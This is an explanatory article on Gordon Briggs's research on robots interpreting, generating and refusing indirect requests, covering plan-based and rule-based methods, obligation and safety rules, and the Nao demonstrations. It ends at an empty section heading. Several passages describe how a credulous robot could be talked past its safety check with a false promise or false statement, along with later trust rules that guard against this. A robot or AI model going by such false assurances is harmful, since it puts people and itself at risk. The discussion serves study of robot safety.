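# Gordon Briggs on how robots understand, make and refuse indirect requests

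## Indirect requests and how machines handled them before 2013

An indirect request is a question or statement that a speaker uses to get someone to do something. "Can you get me a coffee?" is grammatically a question about the hearer's abilities, but people who hear it usually fetch the coffee. A robot may wrongly answer "Yes" and do nothing, or it may treat every sentence that begins with "Can you" as an order and so act on sentences that really were questions. Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues, in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, give the example of a caregiver who asks a physically disabled person "Can you open the door?" to find out whether the person is able to. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, point out that a speaker may also mean both, choosing the question form because they would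 like the coffee and are unsure whether the robot is able, or allowed, to serve it.

Gordon Briggs, a computer scientist, began to work on such sentences with Matthias Scheutz at the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory of Tufts University. *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) describes the robot software at the centre of this work. A longer article with Tom Williams in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction* (Briggs, Williams and Scheutz, 2017) adds experiments with people. Briggs wrote a doctoral thesis on socially appropriate dialogue between people and robots, *Toward Dialogue and Reasoning Mechanisms* (Briggs, 2016), and then moved to the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington as a postdoctoral fellow. Briggs was still at the laboratory, in its Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial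 Intelligence, when *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) was published.

### Literal and intended meaning

A directive is an utterance meant to get the hearer to do something, such as a command, request or instruction. Its literal meaning is what the words and grammar express, and its intended meaning is what the speaker wants the hearer to take from them. The two are the same in "Get me a coffee." When they differ, linguists call the utterance an indirect speech act. Not all indirect speech acts are requests. For example, "Did you see the bear behind you?" is a question used as a warning. But as Ruytenbeek notes in *Indirect Speech Acts*, theorists and experimenters have mostly studied indirect requests, and roboticists have done the same.

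Indirect requests differ in how much the hearer has to infer. In a 2013 example from Briggs and Scheutz, a supervisor, Alice, has told a cleaning robot to sweep a large room with a co-worker, Bob. The robot could make a direct request by telling Bob "Sweep the floor!" It could also ask "Can you sweep the floor?" or say "I need you to sweep the floor." These are conventionally indirect because English speakers use such forms for requests so regularly that Bob doesn't need to puzzle over them. Or the robot could hint by saying "Alice wants the floor swept," which is unconventionally indirect. No fixed form marks this as a request, so Bob has to know who Alice is and what her wishes have to do with him to work out that he should sweep.

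The philosopher John Searle gave the classic explanation of indirect requests in 1975. Speech acts have felicity conditions, which must hold for someone to properly make or accept a directive. For a request, the hearer must be able to do the thing and the speaker must want it done. The utterance must also concern a future act of the hearer's and count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. Searle observed that the usual indirect forms refer to these conditions. A speaker who says "Can you pass the salt?" is asking about the hearer's ability, and one who says "I want you to pass the salt" is stating a wish. On this account, the first speaker performs two acts, asking a question and thereby making a request. That explains why a question about the hearer's ability works as a request when a question about the price of salt normally would not.

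Searle drew on Paul Grice to explain how a hearer gets from the question to the request. Grice, also writing in 1975, treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which each contribution should "be relevant". He separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. Suppose a guest remarks "It's cold in here" to a host standing by an open window. The host can feel the cold too, so the remark is of little use as a report on the temperature. The host assumes the guest had some reason for making it, looks for one, and shuts the window.

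Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued in a 1987 book that speakers make requests indirectly to be polite. People want others to respect them and to leave them free to act as they choose. An utterance that goes against either wish is a face-threatening act, such as an order to someone who has no duty to obey the speaker. Brown and Levinson described strategies for softening the threat, and Briggs and Scheutz took four of them for requests, in rough order from least to most polite: make the request bluntly, use a conventional indirect form, drop a hint, or say nothing. This ordering matters to a robot's designer because, unlike Searle's and Grice's ideas, it applies to the requests the robot makes as well as those it hears.

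### Stored rules

Programmers had two ways of getting from literal to intended meaning before 2013. The simpler is the idiomatic approach. If people nearly always mean "Can you X?" as a request for X, the programmer stores that as a rule, and the robot replaces the question with the request whenever it hears that form. The robot doesn't need to work out the speaker's goals, and applying the rule takes almost no computation.

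Briggs and Scheutz cite Wilske and Kruijff (2006), *Service robots dealing with indirect speech acts*, as their example of this approach. Wilske and Kruijff modelled a robot that tries to interpret indirect requests while serving people. When the robot is uncertain about a reading, it can ask the person for clarification, and it adapts its later interpretations to the answer. According to Sarathy and colleagues, the model also takes into account whether an action is feasible, the robot's current mode of operation and the history of the interaction. They criticise it for leaving out the speaker's beliefs. If the robot judges an action feasible, it takes the utterance as a request and acts at once, whether or not the speaker knew that the robot was capable of it. If a new owner asked "Can you carry a tray?" just to learn what the robot could do, it might start carrying one.

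Stored rules also cover only the forms someone thought to store. Perrault and Allen (1980) raised this objection in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* to a compact set of rules that the linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff had proposed in 1975. Under those rules, a speaker conveys a request by stating that he or she wants the action, or by asking whether the hearer can do it, is willing to do it, or will do it anyway. The rules cover "Can you pass the salt?" and "I want you to pass the salt", but not "Is the salt near you?" or "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt", which people can also use to get the salt. Perrault and Allen thought it misguided to keep adding rules, since a longer list would still not explain why "Do you want to pass the salt?" can be a request when "Does he want to pass the salt?" cannot.

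### Reasoning about plans

The alternative is the inferential approach, in which the hearer works out the intended meaning by reasoning about the speaker's goals and plans. Perrault and Allen started from the fact that people help one another without being asked. A customer says "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has guessed that the customer wants to get steaks and has decided to help, and might have done so even if the customer had meant to fetch them in person. On this view, a speaker makes an indirect request by counting on such helpfulness and intending the hearer to recognize that.

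To make the idea precise they extended *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts*, by Philip Cohen and Perrault, which treats an utterance as a step in a plan, on a par with physical actions. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To pass the salt you must have it, and afterwards the other person has it. Some actions also have what Perrault and Allen call a body, a state that the agent brings about in the course of performing them. They define a request as follows. Its precondition is that the speaker wants the hearer to do some action, and its effect is that the hearer wants to do it. Its body is that the hearer *believes* the speaker wants it, or in symbols

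B(hearer, W(speaker, action)),

where B stands for "believes" and W for "wants". The definition is silent about grammar. An imperative is the standard way of producing this belief, but a question will do if the hearer can get from it to the same place and the speaker intended as much.

The hearer gets there by running the speaker's planning in reverse. Someone who wants an action presumably wants its effects. Someone who wants a precondition to hold probably wants the action that it makes possible. And someone who wants to know whether a thing is true may well want it to be true. With "Do you have the salt?" the reasoning goes like this:

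1. The speaker has asked the hearer to say whether the hearer has the salt.
2. The effect of an answer would be that the speaker knows, so the speaker wants to know whether the hearer has the salt.
3. The speaker may therefore want the hearer to have it.
4. Having the salt is a precondition of passing it, so the speaker wants the hearer to pass it.
5. The speaker intended the hearer to draw these conclusions. The hearer's belief that the speaker wants the salt passed is then the body of a request, and the hearer can treat the question as one.

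"Can you reach the salt?" takes a couple more steps, because reaching the salt is a way of getting it. "Is the salt near you?" takes one step more than that, because the salt has to be near you before you can reach it. No one has to write a separate rule for either question.

None of these inferences is certain, and at most points several are possible, so Perrault and Allen's program scores the candidate plans. It lowers the score of a plan that the agent could not carry out or whose result already holds. The second test leads it to reject the literal reading of "Do you have the salt?" when both people at a dinner table can see the salt cellar, because the speaker already knows the answer and has no reason to ask for it. The program also ranks conclusions that the speaker meant the hearer to reach above those that the hearer merely happens to reach.

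That preference rests on a distinction between volunteering help and responding to a request. Someone who hears "Do you know the secret?" may take it as a plain yes-or-no question, guess that the speaker would like to hear the secret, and tell it out of kindness. Or the hearer may recognize that the speaker meant the question as a request to be told. The distinction is easy to overlook because the hearer tells the secret either way, but the speaker asked for it only in the second case. When the program infers several incompatible intentions, it uses the literal reading, on the grounds that the speaker could not have relied on the hearer to pick the right one.

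Context can also affect whether a question should be understood as a request. Perrault and Allen imagine someone who walks into a room full of job candidates, says they want to know how many can write a sort/merge program, and then asks each one, "Can you write a sort/merge?" The candidates should answer the question rather than start programming. A robot that takes into account what it already expects the speaker to want will interpret the question literally, whereas one that simply follows a rule treating "Can you X?" as a request would start writing the program.

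Perrault and Allen tested a working version as a simulated information clerk at a railway station, a setting they chose because conversations there are short and customers have few goals. It accepted simple English sentences and handled every example in the paper. This shows that the method can run on a computer, but it is weak evidence of how the method would fare in open conversation, since the examples were their own and the setting limited the possible goals. The search grows with the number of actions and goals the program must consider, and Perrault and Allen conceded that an efficient system would almost certainly "short-cut many of the inference chains". Briggs and Scheutz also object to the amount of computation. They give no timings, but searching through a space of plans each time someone says "Can you get me a coffee?" is wasteful when the answer is nearly always the same.

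Besides being slow, plan reasoning finds requests where people do not normally hear them. "Are you able to reach the salt?" asks about the same ability as "Can you reach the salt?", so plan reasoning infers a request from both, although only the "can" version normally conveys one. Perrault and Allen admitted that they saw no obvious way to prevent this except by making the scoring sensitive to the exact wording. The linguist Jerrold Sadock had already offered an explanation for the difference, that "Can you...?" is an idiom and simply means the request. Gretchen Brown objected in 1980 that this makes it hard to see why people so naturally answer "Yes" before they pass the salt. Brown proposed "frozen" forms, which lead directly from the wording to the request but keep a link to the ordinary rule behind it, so that the hearer can still find a suitable reply to the question.

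Perrault and Allen also set obligations aside. In their model, a hearer who recognises a request may then adopt the speaker's goal, regardless of whether the speaker is a supervisor, a colleague or a stranger. This is harmless in a program that plays a railway clerk, because the clerk's job is to help whoever comes to the window. But a robot that works among people of different rank needs to know whom it must obey and whom it may give orders to. Briggs and Scheutz built that knowledge into their 2013 system, which also used both stored rules and plan reasoning.

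## The 2013 architecture: working out what is meant and choosing how to ask

Briggs and Scheutz used stored rules to handle fixed forms such as "Can you get me a coffee?" and a planner to handle utterances and actions that no rule covers. The robot also uses both to make its own requests, so its knowledge of rank and duty affects what it says. They built the system in the Agent Development Environment (ADE), the Tufts laboratory's software framework for assembling robots from separate components that exchange data.

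### From sound to belief

Suppose Alice asks the robot "Can you sweep the floor?" A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language-processing component then parses the sentence, works out which things its words refer to, and produces a first analysis of the literal meaning. The result is a short record of the type of utterance, the speaker, the addressee, the content, and any modifiers such as "please" or "yet":

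AskYN(Alice, robot, can(robot, sweep(robot, floor)), {}).

AskYN marks a yes-or-no question, and the empty braces mean that there were no modifiers.

The pragmatics component compares this record with its stored rules. A pragmatic rule consists of an utterance form, the contexts in which the rule applies, and the beliefs that the robot should adopt on hearing that form in such a context. Briggs and Scheutz (2011), in *Facilitating Mental Modeling in Collaborative Human-Robot Interaction through Adverbial Cues*, had first written rules of this kind for small words that reveal what a speaker believes. From "Are you at home?" the hearer learns that the speaker wants to know whether the hearer is at home. From "Are you at home yet?" the hearer also learns that the speaker thinks the hearer means to be there. The rule for the second question therefore adds

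B(speaker, G(hearer, at(hearer, home))),

where G stands for "has the goal".

The idiomatic approach needs no extra mechanism, because a rule can link the form of a question to the beliefs that go with a request. In 2017, Briggs and Scheutz published such a rule for "Can you stop?" It gives the question a literal meaning, that the speaker wants to know whether the robot is able to stop, and an intended meaning, that the speaker wants it to stop. By then each rule stored both meanings, whereas a 2013 rule had one set of beliefs and a marker showing whether they matched the literal meaning.

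Applying a rule changes what the robot believes the speaker wants, but does not by itself make the robot act. This was already true of plain commands in 2011. If Alice orders the robot to go to the hall, it comes to believe that she wants it to be there and that she wants to know whether it has adopted that goal. The second belief gives it a reason to answer "OK." It adopts the goal only if it also believes that Alice has authority over it. Briggs and Scheutz later used this distinction between understanding a directive and adopting its goal to let a robot refuse.

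In 2015, Williams, Briggs and colleagues pointed out in *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions* that the 2013 system looks for one rule that applies and draws one conclusion from it. This is awkward when a general rule and a more specific one both fit, or when the robot is unsure what it heard. They extended the laboratory's robot architecture, DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Recognition and Cognition), to combine every applicable rule and track how confident the robot can be in each conclusion. If too much doubt remains, the robot asks, for example, whether it should carry out an action or whether the speaker only wants information.

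### Making sense of a reply

The pragmatics component passes its conclusions to a belief store, which holds the robot's beliefs, including those about what other people believe and want. Meanwhile, an action recogniser matches the utterance to one of the planner's speech acts, such as telling someone a location. The planner is the inferential part of the system. It uses a standard planning algorithm, GraphPlan, to combine physical actions and speech acts into plans for reaching a goal. The speech acts include those that Perrault and Allen defined.

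Perrault and Allen's railway clerk had to guess what the customer wanted. Briggs and Scheutz set their planner an easier problem, because the goal in question is the robot's own. The robot has asked someone for help and needs to see how the reply bears on its goal. It has already found a set of plans for getting there and is carrying out one of them, with a counter to mark the current step. When that step is the other person's, the robot waits to see what the person says or does. There are then four possibilities:

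1. **The expected step.** The person does what the current plan calls for, and the plan goes on.
2. **A later step of the same plan.** The robot moves its counter forward to that step, as long as the rest of the plan will still achieve the goal. If it won't, the robot considers other plans.
3. **A step of another known plan.** The robot switches to that plan, after the same check, and continues from there.
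4. **No known plan.** The robot cannot account for what the person did.

Briggs and Scheutz illustrate this with a service robot that has to get to a building's mailroom. The robot knows that the building has a mailroom, a cafeteria and a bathroom, but not where they are. It also knows there is a map online, and it can see Bob nearby. Only one of the plans in the example begins with something the robot can do itself, so it adopts that plan and asks "Do you know where the mailroom is?" A simple "Yes" from Bob would be the expected next step, and the robot would still need to get the location from him.

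Bob's reply, "It is the second door on the right," matches the fourth step of the plan, in which he tells the robot where the mailroom is. The robot skips the steps in between and starts the fifth, which is to go there. It doesn't have to decide whether Bob understood the question as a request or gave the location out of kindness, because the plan continues the same way in either case.

If Bob answers the question with a command, such as "Follow me," the current plan has no step for it. But another plan begins with Bob telling the robot to follow him, so the robot switches to that plan and carries out its second step, which is to follow him. Other plans cover Bob offering to look the mailroom up online or suggesting that the robot do so. If Bob just gestures and walks off, the planner could treat this like any other reply, but Briggs and Scheutz still needed software to recognise such movements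 and left that to future work.

The method assumes that Bob has understood the robot's goal. Briggs and Scheutz justify this with Grice's principle of relevance, under which a cooperative person's reply should relate to what the robot wants. When a reply fits no known plan, the robot should conclude that the assumption was wrong. It could then try to infer what goal Bob thought it had, or tell him that it doesn't understand and is trying to get to the mailroom. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrate neither remedy. They also acknowledge that Bob may have understood the goal and be following a plan that the robot knows too little to discover.

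The robot can also fail to detect a misunderstanding. The planner represents Bob's "Follow me" as a request that the robot follow him, with no destination. If Bob misheard the question and thought the robot wanted the bathroom, his reply would still match a step in one of the robot's plans, and the robot would follow him to the wrong room.

The method also can't interpret a hint that opens a conversation. If a supervisor walks in and remarks that the floor is filthy, the remark isn't a reply to anything, so the robot has no plans to compare it with. The robot would have to work out the supervisor's goal from scratch or have a stored rule for that situation. Williams and colleagues used stored rules for remarks such as "Commander Z needs a medical kit." Their rules take into account the beliefs the robot attributes to the speaker, including which of the two is the subordinate.

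### What to say

When the robot needs a person's help, the planner looks for something to say that will make the person want to help. In Perrault and Allen's model, an action called "cause to want" lets a hearer take on any speaker's goal, which Briggs and Scheutz consider unrealistic.

They replace this action with rules about particular social obligations. The rule for sweeping applies if Bob believes that he has the role of janitor, that Alice is his supervisor, and that Alice wants the floor swept. Its effect is that Bob wants to sweep the floor:

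B(Bob, role(Bob, janitor)) ∧ B(Bob, supervisor(Alice, Bob)) ∧ B(Bob, W(Alice, swept(floor))) → W(Bob, sweep(Bob, floor)).

The robot can't change who does which job or who reports to whom. What it can do is tell Bob what Alice wants.

Rules like this one keep the robot from making inappropriate requests without a separate ban on them. The robot doesn't order a colleague to sweep because, under these rules, the order would create no obligation and so would not get the floor swept. If nothing the robot could say would create an obligation, the planner finds no plan and the robot makes no request. Saying nothing is also the most polite of the strategies that Briggs and Scheutz took from Brown and Levinson.

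These rules cover only some of the reasons people help each other. Colleagues also do favours, but in this example Bob sweeps only because he owes it to his supervisor. Briggs and Scheutz accept that people's reasons for adopting someone else's goal can be quite complex, and offer obligation as a straightforward way to handle some cases. Designers also have to supply a rule for each duty, which brings back some of the trouble with stored rules, because a robot whose only such rule was about sweeping would have no way to get anyone to mop.

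### How to say it

Once the planner chooses a speech act, the pragmatics component searches its rules for utterance forms that would convey it. Briggs and Scheutz had already separated "what to say" from "how to say it" in 2011. The robot then chose its wording by how much true information the wording conveyed, and rejected any that implied something it believed false or had no evidence for.

The 2013 system adds politeness. Each rule has a number, η, for how face-threatening the hearer could find the utterance. Briggs and Scheutz give commands a high η and questions and statements a low one. The social context sets an upper limit on η. The limit is higher in workplaces that need direct language to prevent confusion, which may include medical and military ones, and it is higher for a superior speaking to a subordinate than for a subordinate speaking to a superior. The robot uses the most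 direct form whose η does not exceed the limit.

In the floor-sweeping example, the robot wants Bob to sweep. If the two are peers, Bob has an obligation to Alice but none to do what the robot wants. The planner therefore chooses to inform him of her wishes, and the robot says "Alice wants the floor swept." This is a statement with a low η, so the robot uses it whether the workplace favours politeness or directness.

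If the robot is Bob's supervisor, its own wishes are enough to create the obligation, so the planner chooses a request. Where people expect politeness, the command's η is over the limit, so the robot asks "Can you sweep the floor?" This question about Bob's ability conveys the same request and stays under the limit. Where people expect directness, the limit is high enough to allow the command, and the robot says "Sweep the floor" because it prefers the more direct form.

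The robot uses the conventional question "Can you sweep the floor?" to soften a request that the planner has already chosen. It gives the hint "Alice wants the floor swept" because telling Bob this fact is the only way the planner can find to get him to sweep.

It is less clear that people would agree with the robot's choices. Briggs and Scheutz class even "Can you sweep the floor?" as face-threatening between peers, because it implies an authority that the speaker doesn't have. Yet colleagues often ask each other for things this way, and some might prefer it to being told what the boss wants. Briggs and Scheutz report no ratings from people of the robot's choices.

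Gervits, Briggs and Scheutz (2017), in *The Pragmatic Parliament*, criticised the 2013 method for sorting utterances by a fixed order of preference, which limits how far the robot can adapt. In their replacement, the robot ranks the possible wordings separately for directness, politeness, brevity and other qualities. It then combines the rankings by voting, with more votes for the qualities that matter more in the situation. A robot with a low battery says "Plug me in" if directness matters most, followed by brevity, and "Could you plug me in, please?" if politeness matters most.

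To set the weights, they asked 42 people online to read four scenarios and rate how direct, polite and brief the robot should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a robot taking a child's coat at a fancy reception, politeness averaged 92 and directness 58. For a mine-sweeping robot that needed its superior officer to step aside in a training exercise, directness averaged 85 and politeness 42. The 2013 rules conflict in this second case, since the robot's low rank calls for a low limit on η and the military setting for a high one. The raters gave more weight to the setting. This result comes from a single written scenario, but it suggests that a robot can't choose its wording from rank alone.

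### The evidence

Briggs and Scheutz used a simulation to test how the planner handled replies. They modelled the area around their laboratory and placed two simulated robots near each other in a hallway. One had the goal of reaching the mailroom and ran a streamlined version of the architecture. They programmed the other, which played Bob, to respond in a couple of different ways. The first robot handled the replies "It is the second door on the right" and "Follow me" as described above.

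They did not run the full language system, so they could concentrate on the plan reasoning. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the robot could hear someone say "Follow me" and identify the right speech act, although they had already used the components other than the planner on physical robots. For the floor-sweeping requests, they walk through each case. Neither the simulation nor the walkthroughs involved human participants. The simulation shows that the algorithm works on replies its designers had in mind, but not how often it would handle replies they hadn't foreseen.

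Briggs and Scheutz were unsure how much people would use indirect requests with robots. They had assumed that people would, since earlier research suggested that people treat computers much as they treat one another. But they thought indirectness might be unnecessary, or even absent, when a clear superior and subordinate are busy with a task, which is the relationship they expected between people and robots. They called for experiments in a variety of settings. If people turned out to give robots plain orders, a robot would have little use for rules for interpreting "Can you...?", though it would still need to ask people for help and understand their replies.

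## 2015 to 2017: deciding whether to accept a request, and how to reply

When Alice says "Can you sweep the floor?", the 2013 software leaves the robot with a belief about what she wants. The robot still has to decide whether to do it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described how it decides and how it explains a refusal. They start from the output of the 2013 mechanisms, which they write as

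want(β, do(self, φ)),

where β is the person speaking, "self" is the robot, and φ is the goal the person wants it to achieve. The formula doesn't record whether the person gave an order or asked a question, so an indirect request goes through the same checks as a plain command.

### Understanding a request and accepting it

The psychologist Herbert Clark divided the path to mutual understanding into four stages: two people attend to each other, the hearer perceives that the speaker is addressing them, the hearer works out the literal meaning, and the hearer works out what the speaker intends. Clark called the last stage uptake. In 2014 Julian Schlöder proposed separating weak uptake, which is understanding what the speaker proposes, from strong uptake, which is accepting it. A robot that hears "Could you deliver the package?" may understand that this is a request and still refuse it.

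Briggs and Scheutz list five kinds of felicity condition that must hold before the robot accepts:

1. **Knowledge.** The robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity.** It is physically able to do the task, both normally and at this moment.
3. **Goal priority and timing.** It is able to do the task right now.
4. **Social role and obligation.** Its role obliges it to do the task.
5. **Normative permissibility.** Doing the task would not violate any norm.

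Most earlier robots that could refuse a directive did so because they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. Researchers in machine ethics were working on the fifth condition, but Briggs and Scheutz knew of no robot architecture that dealt with all five. They expected full, human-like reasoning about the conditions to remain an open problem for a long time. Even a lack of knowledge is complicated to reason about if the robot can learn, because it should first consider whether someone could teach it the task and how long that would take.

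### The rule for adopting a goal

The fourth and fifth conditions meet in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

Under this rule, agent α adopts φ as a goal if α is obligated to do φ and not permitted to leave φ undone. In standard deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, the second condition would be redundant, because being obligated to do something means not being permitted to leave it undone. But the robot derives the obligation from who is asking and the permission from what the action might cause, so it can be obligated to do something and still be permitted not to do it.

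Two rules give the robot its obligations. It is obligated to do what a superior wants, unless the goal is reserved for administrators. If an administrator wants a reserved goal, the robot is obligated to achieve it. The first rule covers any unreserved goal a superior might have, whereas the 2013 planner needed a rule about sweeping to get Bob to sweep.

The escape clause depends on safety, the only norm in the demonstration. No agent has to achieve an unsafe goal, and a goal is unsafe if achieving it could harm any agent, including the robot. The robot also needs rules about what causes harm. In the demonstration, the rule is that moving forward one metre could harm the robot if there is no support ahead and no exception applies.

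Ackerman pointed out in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that, in practice, an action is acceptable if the robot doesn't know that it is dangerous. A robot with a rule about table edges but none about hot stoves will put its hand on a hot stove if a superior tells it to.

### Four checks

The robot's dialogue component applies the conditions in a fixed order:

1. **Is this a directive for me?** The component looks through the beliefs that the pragmatic rules produced for one of the form "this person wants me to do φ".
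2. **Do I know how to do it?** It asks the goal manager, the component that carries out actions, for a way to achieve φ. If there is none, the robot says "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
3. **Should I adopt the goal?** It asks the belief component whether the goal-adoption rule supports φ. If not, it looks up the facts responsible and builds an explanation from them.
4. **Did the goal fail?** If the robot has adopted the goal, the component asks the goal manager how it is going. If the goal has failed for a known reason, the robot gives the reason. If the reason is unknown, it says "Sorry, I cannot do that."

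If nothing has gone wrong, the robot says "Okay."

No step checks capacity or timing separately. The robot would presumably discover a broken arm at the fourth step, after taking on the goal. The explanations at the third step are also less general than the reasoning behind them, because Briggs and Scheutz wrote the lookup by hand for particular cases.

### At the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks in a video of a Nao, a humanoid robot about 23 inches tall, standing on a table. Briggs gives the commands, according to Vice's *Robots Are Learning How to Say ‘No’ to Humans*. The robot sits down and stands up when Briggs tells it to, saying "Okay" each time. Then Briggs tells it to walk forward, and it replies "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When Briggs repeats the command, the robot says "But, it is unsafe."

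The robot's reason for refusing changes because it learns something between the two commands. When it first hears "Walk forward", it has no beliefs about the edge, and so no grounds for thinking the action unsafe. It also knows how to walk and has an obligation to the speaker. The command therefore passes the second and third checks, and the robot adopts the goal. The stored procedure for walking forward uses the sonar sensors to look for hazards, and they detect no surface ahead. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and adds to the robot's beliefs that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. In its first refusal, which comes from the fourth check, the robot reports that failure.

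When Briggs repeats the command, the robot already believes there is no support ahead. From this it infers that walking forward could harm it, that the goal is therefore unsafe, and that it has permission not to pursue the goal. The command fails the third check, and the robot never submits the goal to the goal manager. Unlike the first refusal, which is the kind of report a robot might make if a motor had stalled, this one uses the robot's norms.

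Briggs then says "I will catch you," and the robot says "Okay." When he next says "Walk forward," it steps off the table and he catches it. The promise counts as an exception to the rule about missing support. Briggs and Scheutz don't describe any check that the promise is true or that the speaker is close enough to keep it. They also don't explain why the sonar test that stopped the first attempt doesn't stop this one. In their Scientific American article, *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, they called the robot "credulous" and acknowledged that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table.

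Two further videos use an obstacle instead of an edge. In one, a robot named Shafer refuses to walk into the obstacle until Briggs tells it that the obstacle isn't solid. In the other, Briggs asks a robot named Dempster to turn off its obstacle detection. Armbrecht (2015) quotes Dempster's answer: "You are not authorized to do that." Dempster bases this refusal on the rules about superiors and administrators.

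Together, the two videos show a weakness in Dempster's rules. The rules stop an unauthorised person from switching off the detector, but a false statement about the obstacle could have much the same result. Briggs and Scheutz give no rule about whose statements the robot should believe.

Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, added such a rule to a later version of the laboratory's software. The robot accepts a claim it can't verify only if it trusts the speaker. In a demonstration, it refuses to walk backward because it has no rear sensors. When a person says the area behind it is safe, the robot replies that it can't know this "because I do not trust you." The rule would have blocked "I will catch you" from a stranger, but not from a trusted person who was lying or mistaken. Scheutz and colleagues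 also warn that an impostor might imitate a trusted person's voice.

The 2015 demonstrations show that the components work together on a physical robot in a few situations that the designers chose. Briggs and Scheutz called them proofs of concept. They planned to run many direct and indirect directives through the software in varied situations, such as when the robot was busy or had broken arms, and to ask people online to rate the replies. They also planned to have people command the robot in person.

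### Replying to both meanings

A refusal is harder to word when the request was indirect. "Can you get me a coffee?" is literally about the robot's capacity, but the robot might refuse because of its role or its norms. If it says "Sorry, I am not permitted to serve coffee," the speaker still doesn't know whether it is able to. In 2017 Briggs and Scheutz compared several ways of replying, judging each by whether it is correct, informative, brief and polite. The first three criteria come from Grice's maxims of conversation.

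The simplest strategy is to respond only to the intended meaning. The robot says "Okay" and gets the coffee, as if the person had said "Get me a coffee." The reply is brief, and many existing dialogue systems worked this way. But Briggs and Scheutz cite psychological experiments in which people preferred replies that dealt with both the literal and the intended meaning, and found them more polite. For example, people preferred "Yes. Here you go" to just "Here you go" as a reply to "Could you give me an X?"

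The robot could instead answer the literal question and then respond to the request. In the coffee example, it can say "Yes, I can. I'll do that right away." This doesn't suit "Would you mind getting off my foot?", because answering "No," meaning that the robot doesn't mind, adds nothing useful, and answering "Yes" is rude. The speaker just wants the robot to move, so here it should respond only to the intended meaning.

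Answering in two parts also causes trouble when the parts conflict. Suppose someone asks a robot "Could you grab me a glass of water?" and the robot is able and allowed to, but is busy with something more important. If it says "Yes. Sorry, I am busy with a higher priority task," the person will probably take the "Yes" as agreement and then hear the robot take it back. Briggs and Scheutz's solution is to acknowledge the conflict in the second part: "Yes. But now I am busy with a higher priority task." The "but" makes it clearer that "Yes" answered the question about ability and that the rest refuses the request.

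They contrast this with Wilske and Kruijff's service robot, which in such a case responds only to the literal form of the request and so avoids saying that it is busy. The person may hear "Yes" and wait for a glass of water that the robot never brings. If the person says "I would like you to get me a coffee," a robot that merely acknowledges the wish and does nothing may instead seem dismissive.

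To reply to both meanings, the robot has to keep both. Each pragmatic rule in the 2017 system therefore has the form

U<sub>C</sub> := ⟨B<sub>lit</sub>, B<sub>int</sub>, θ⟩.

Here U is the utterance form, C is the context, and B<sub>lit</sub> and B<sub>int</sub> are the sets of beliefs that go with the literal and intended meanings. θ is the face-threat value, written η in the 2013 paper. For a plain command the two sets of beliefs are the same, so the programmer writes only one.

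The robot normally responds to the literal meaning first and records whether its response was positive, negative or neutral. If the intended meaning is different, it then responds to that, adding a "but" if the second response conflicts with the first. For questions like "Would you mind...?", a programmer can put the request in both the literal and intended sets, so that the robot responds only to the request.

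Briggs and Scheutz had not yet built the most flexible strategy, in which the robot would work out both responses before speaking and then choose a wording to suit the situation. They suggested that the voting method of Gervits and colleagues might help, but that method ranks single utterances, and a reply to an indirect request may need two. The robot would also need to recognise what kind of social situation it was in.

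The 2017 demonstration again used a Nao. When a person asks "Do you have a name?", the robot says "Yes. My name is Shafer," answering both the question and the implied request for its name. When the person says "I need you to turn right," it says "Okay" and turns. While it is turning, the person asks "Can you stop?", and it says "Yes" and stops. In each case the reply fits the literal wording and the robot also does what the speaker wanted.

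### An indirect request at the table edge

Neither paper's printed transcript shows the robot refusing an indirect request. The robot refuses "Walk forward" in the 2015 paper and "Go straight please" in the 2017 paper. The second is also a direct command, because "please" changes only the rule's face-threat value. The robot first replies "Okay..." because the goal is in progress, then apologises when the goal fails.

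The published rules do allow a prediction. The following example is constructed and comes from neither paper. Suppose the robot is at the table edge, already believes that there is no support ahead, and hears "Could you walk forward?" Suppose also that it has a rule for this question modelled on the one for "Can you stop?":

- **Literal meaning:** the speaker wants to know whether the robot is able to move forward one metre.
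- **Intended meaning:** the speaker wants the robot to move forward one metre.

In the 2017 demonstration, the robot first considers the literal meaning. Its stored beliefs include that it can move forward one metre, so it answers "Yes" and records a positive response. It then applies the four checks to the intended meaning. The utterance contains a directive, and the robot knows how to walk. If the speaker is a superior, the robot is obliged to act, but the missing support makes the goal unsafe and gives it permission not to, so the command fails the third check. Since the refusal conflicts with the "Yes", the robot should say something like "Yes. But it is unsafe."

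If the robot hasn't yet detected the edge, it would again answer "Yes," adopt the goal, and find with its sonar that there was no support. It might then say "But I cannot do that as there is no support ahead," which would seem to conflict with its first answer. Both statements are defensible, because the first is about what the robot can normally do and the second is about what it can do now. The capacity condition includes both, but the robot's stored belief about its abilities doesn't distinguish them.

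The closest published demonstration comes from Scheutz and colleagues. A person asks "Andy, can you do a squat?" and the robot replies that it can't because it doesn't know how. The question could be a request or a real question about ability. The software represents both readings and doesn't have to choose between them, because the same answer works for either. The autonomous robot turns down an indirectly phrased request, but only for lack of knowledge. To refuse on grounds of safety or rank, it would need to distinguish being able to do something from being willing to do it.

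In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues also used videos of a robot objecting to a player's indirect request for a hint in a board game, but to study how people reacted to the robot's wording.

### Briggs's case for refusal

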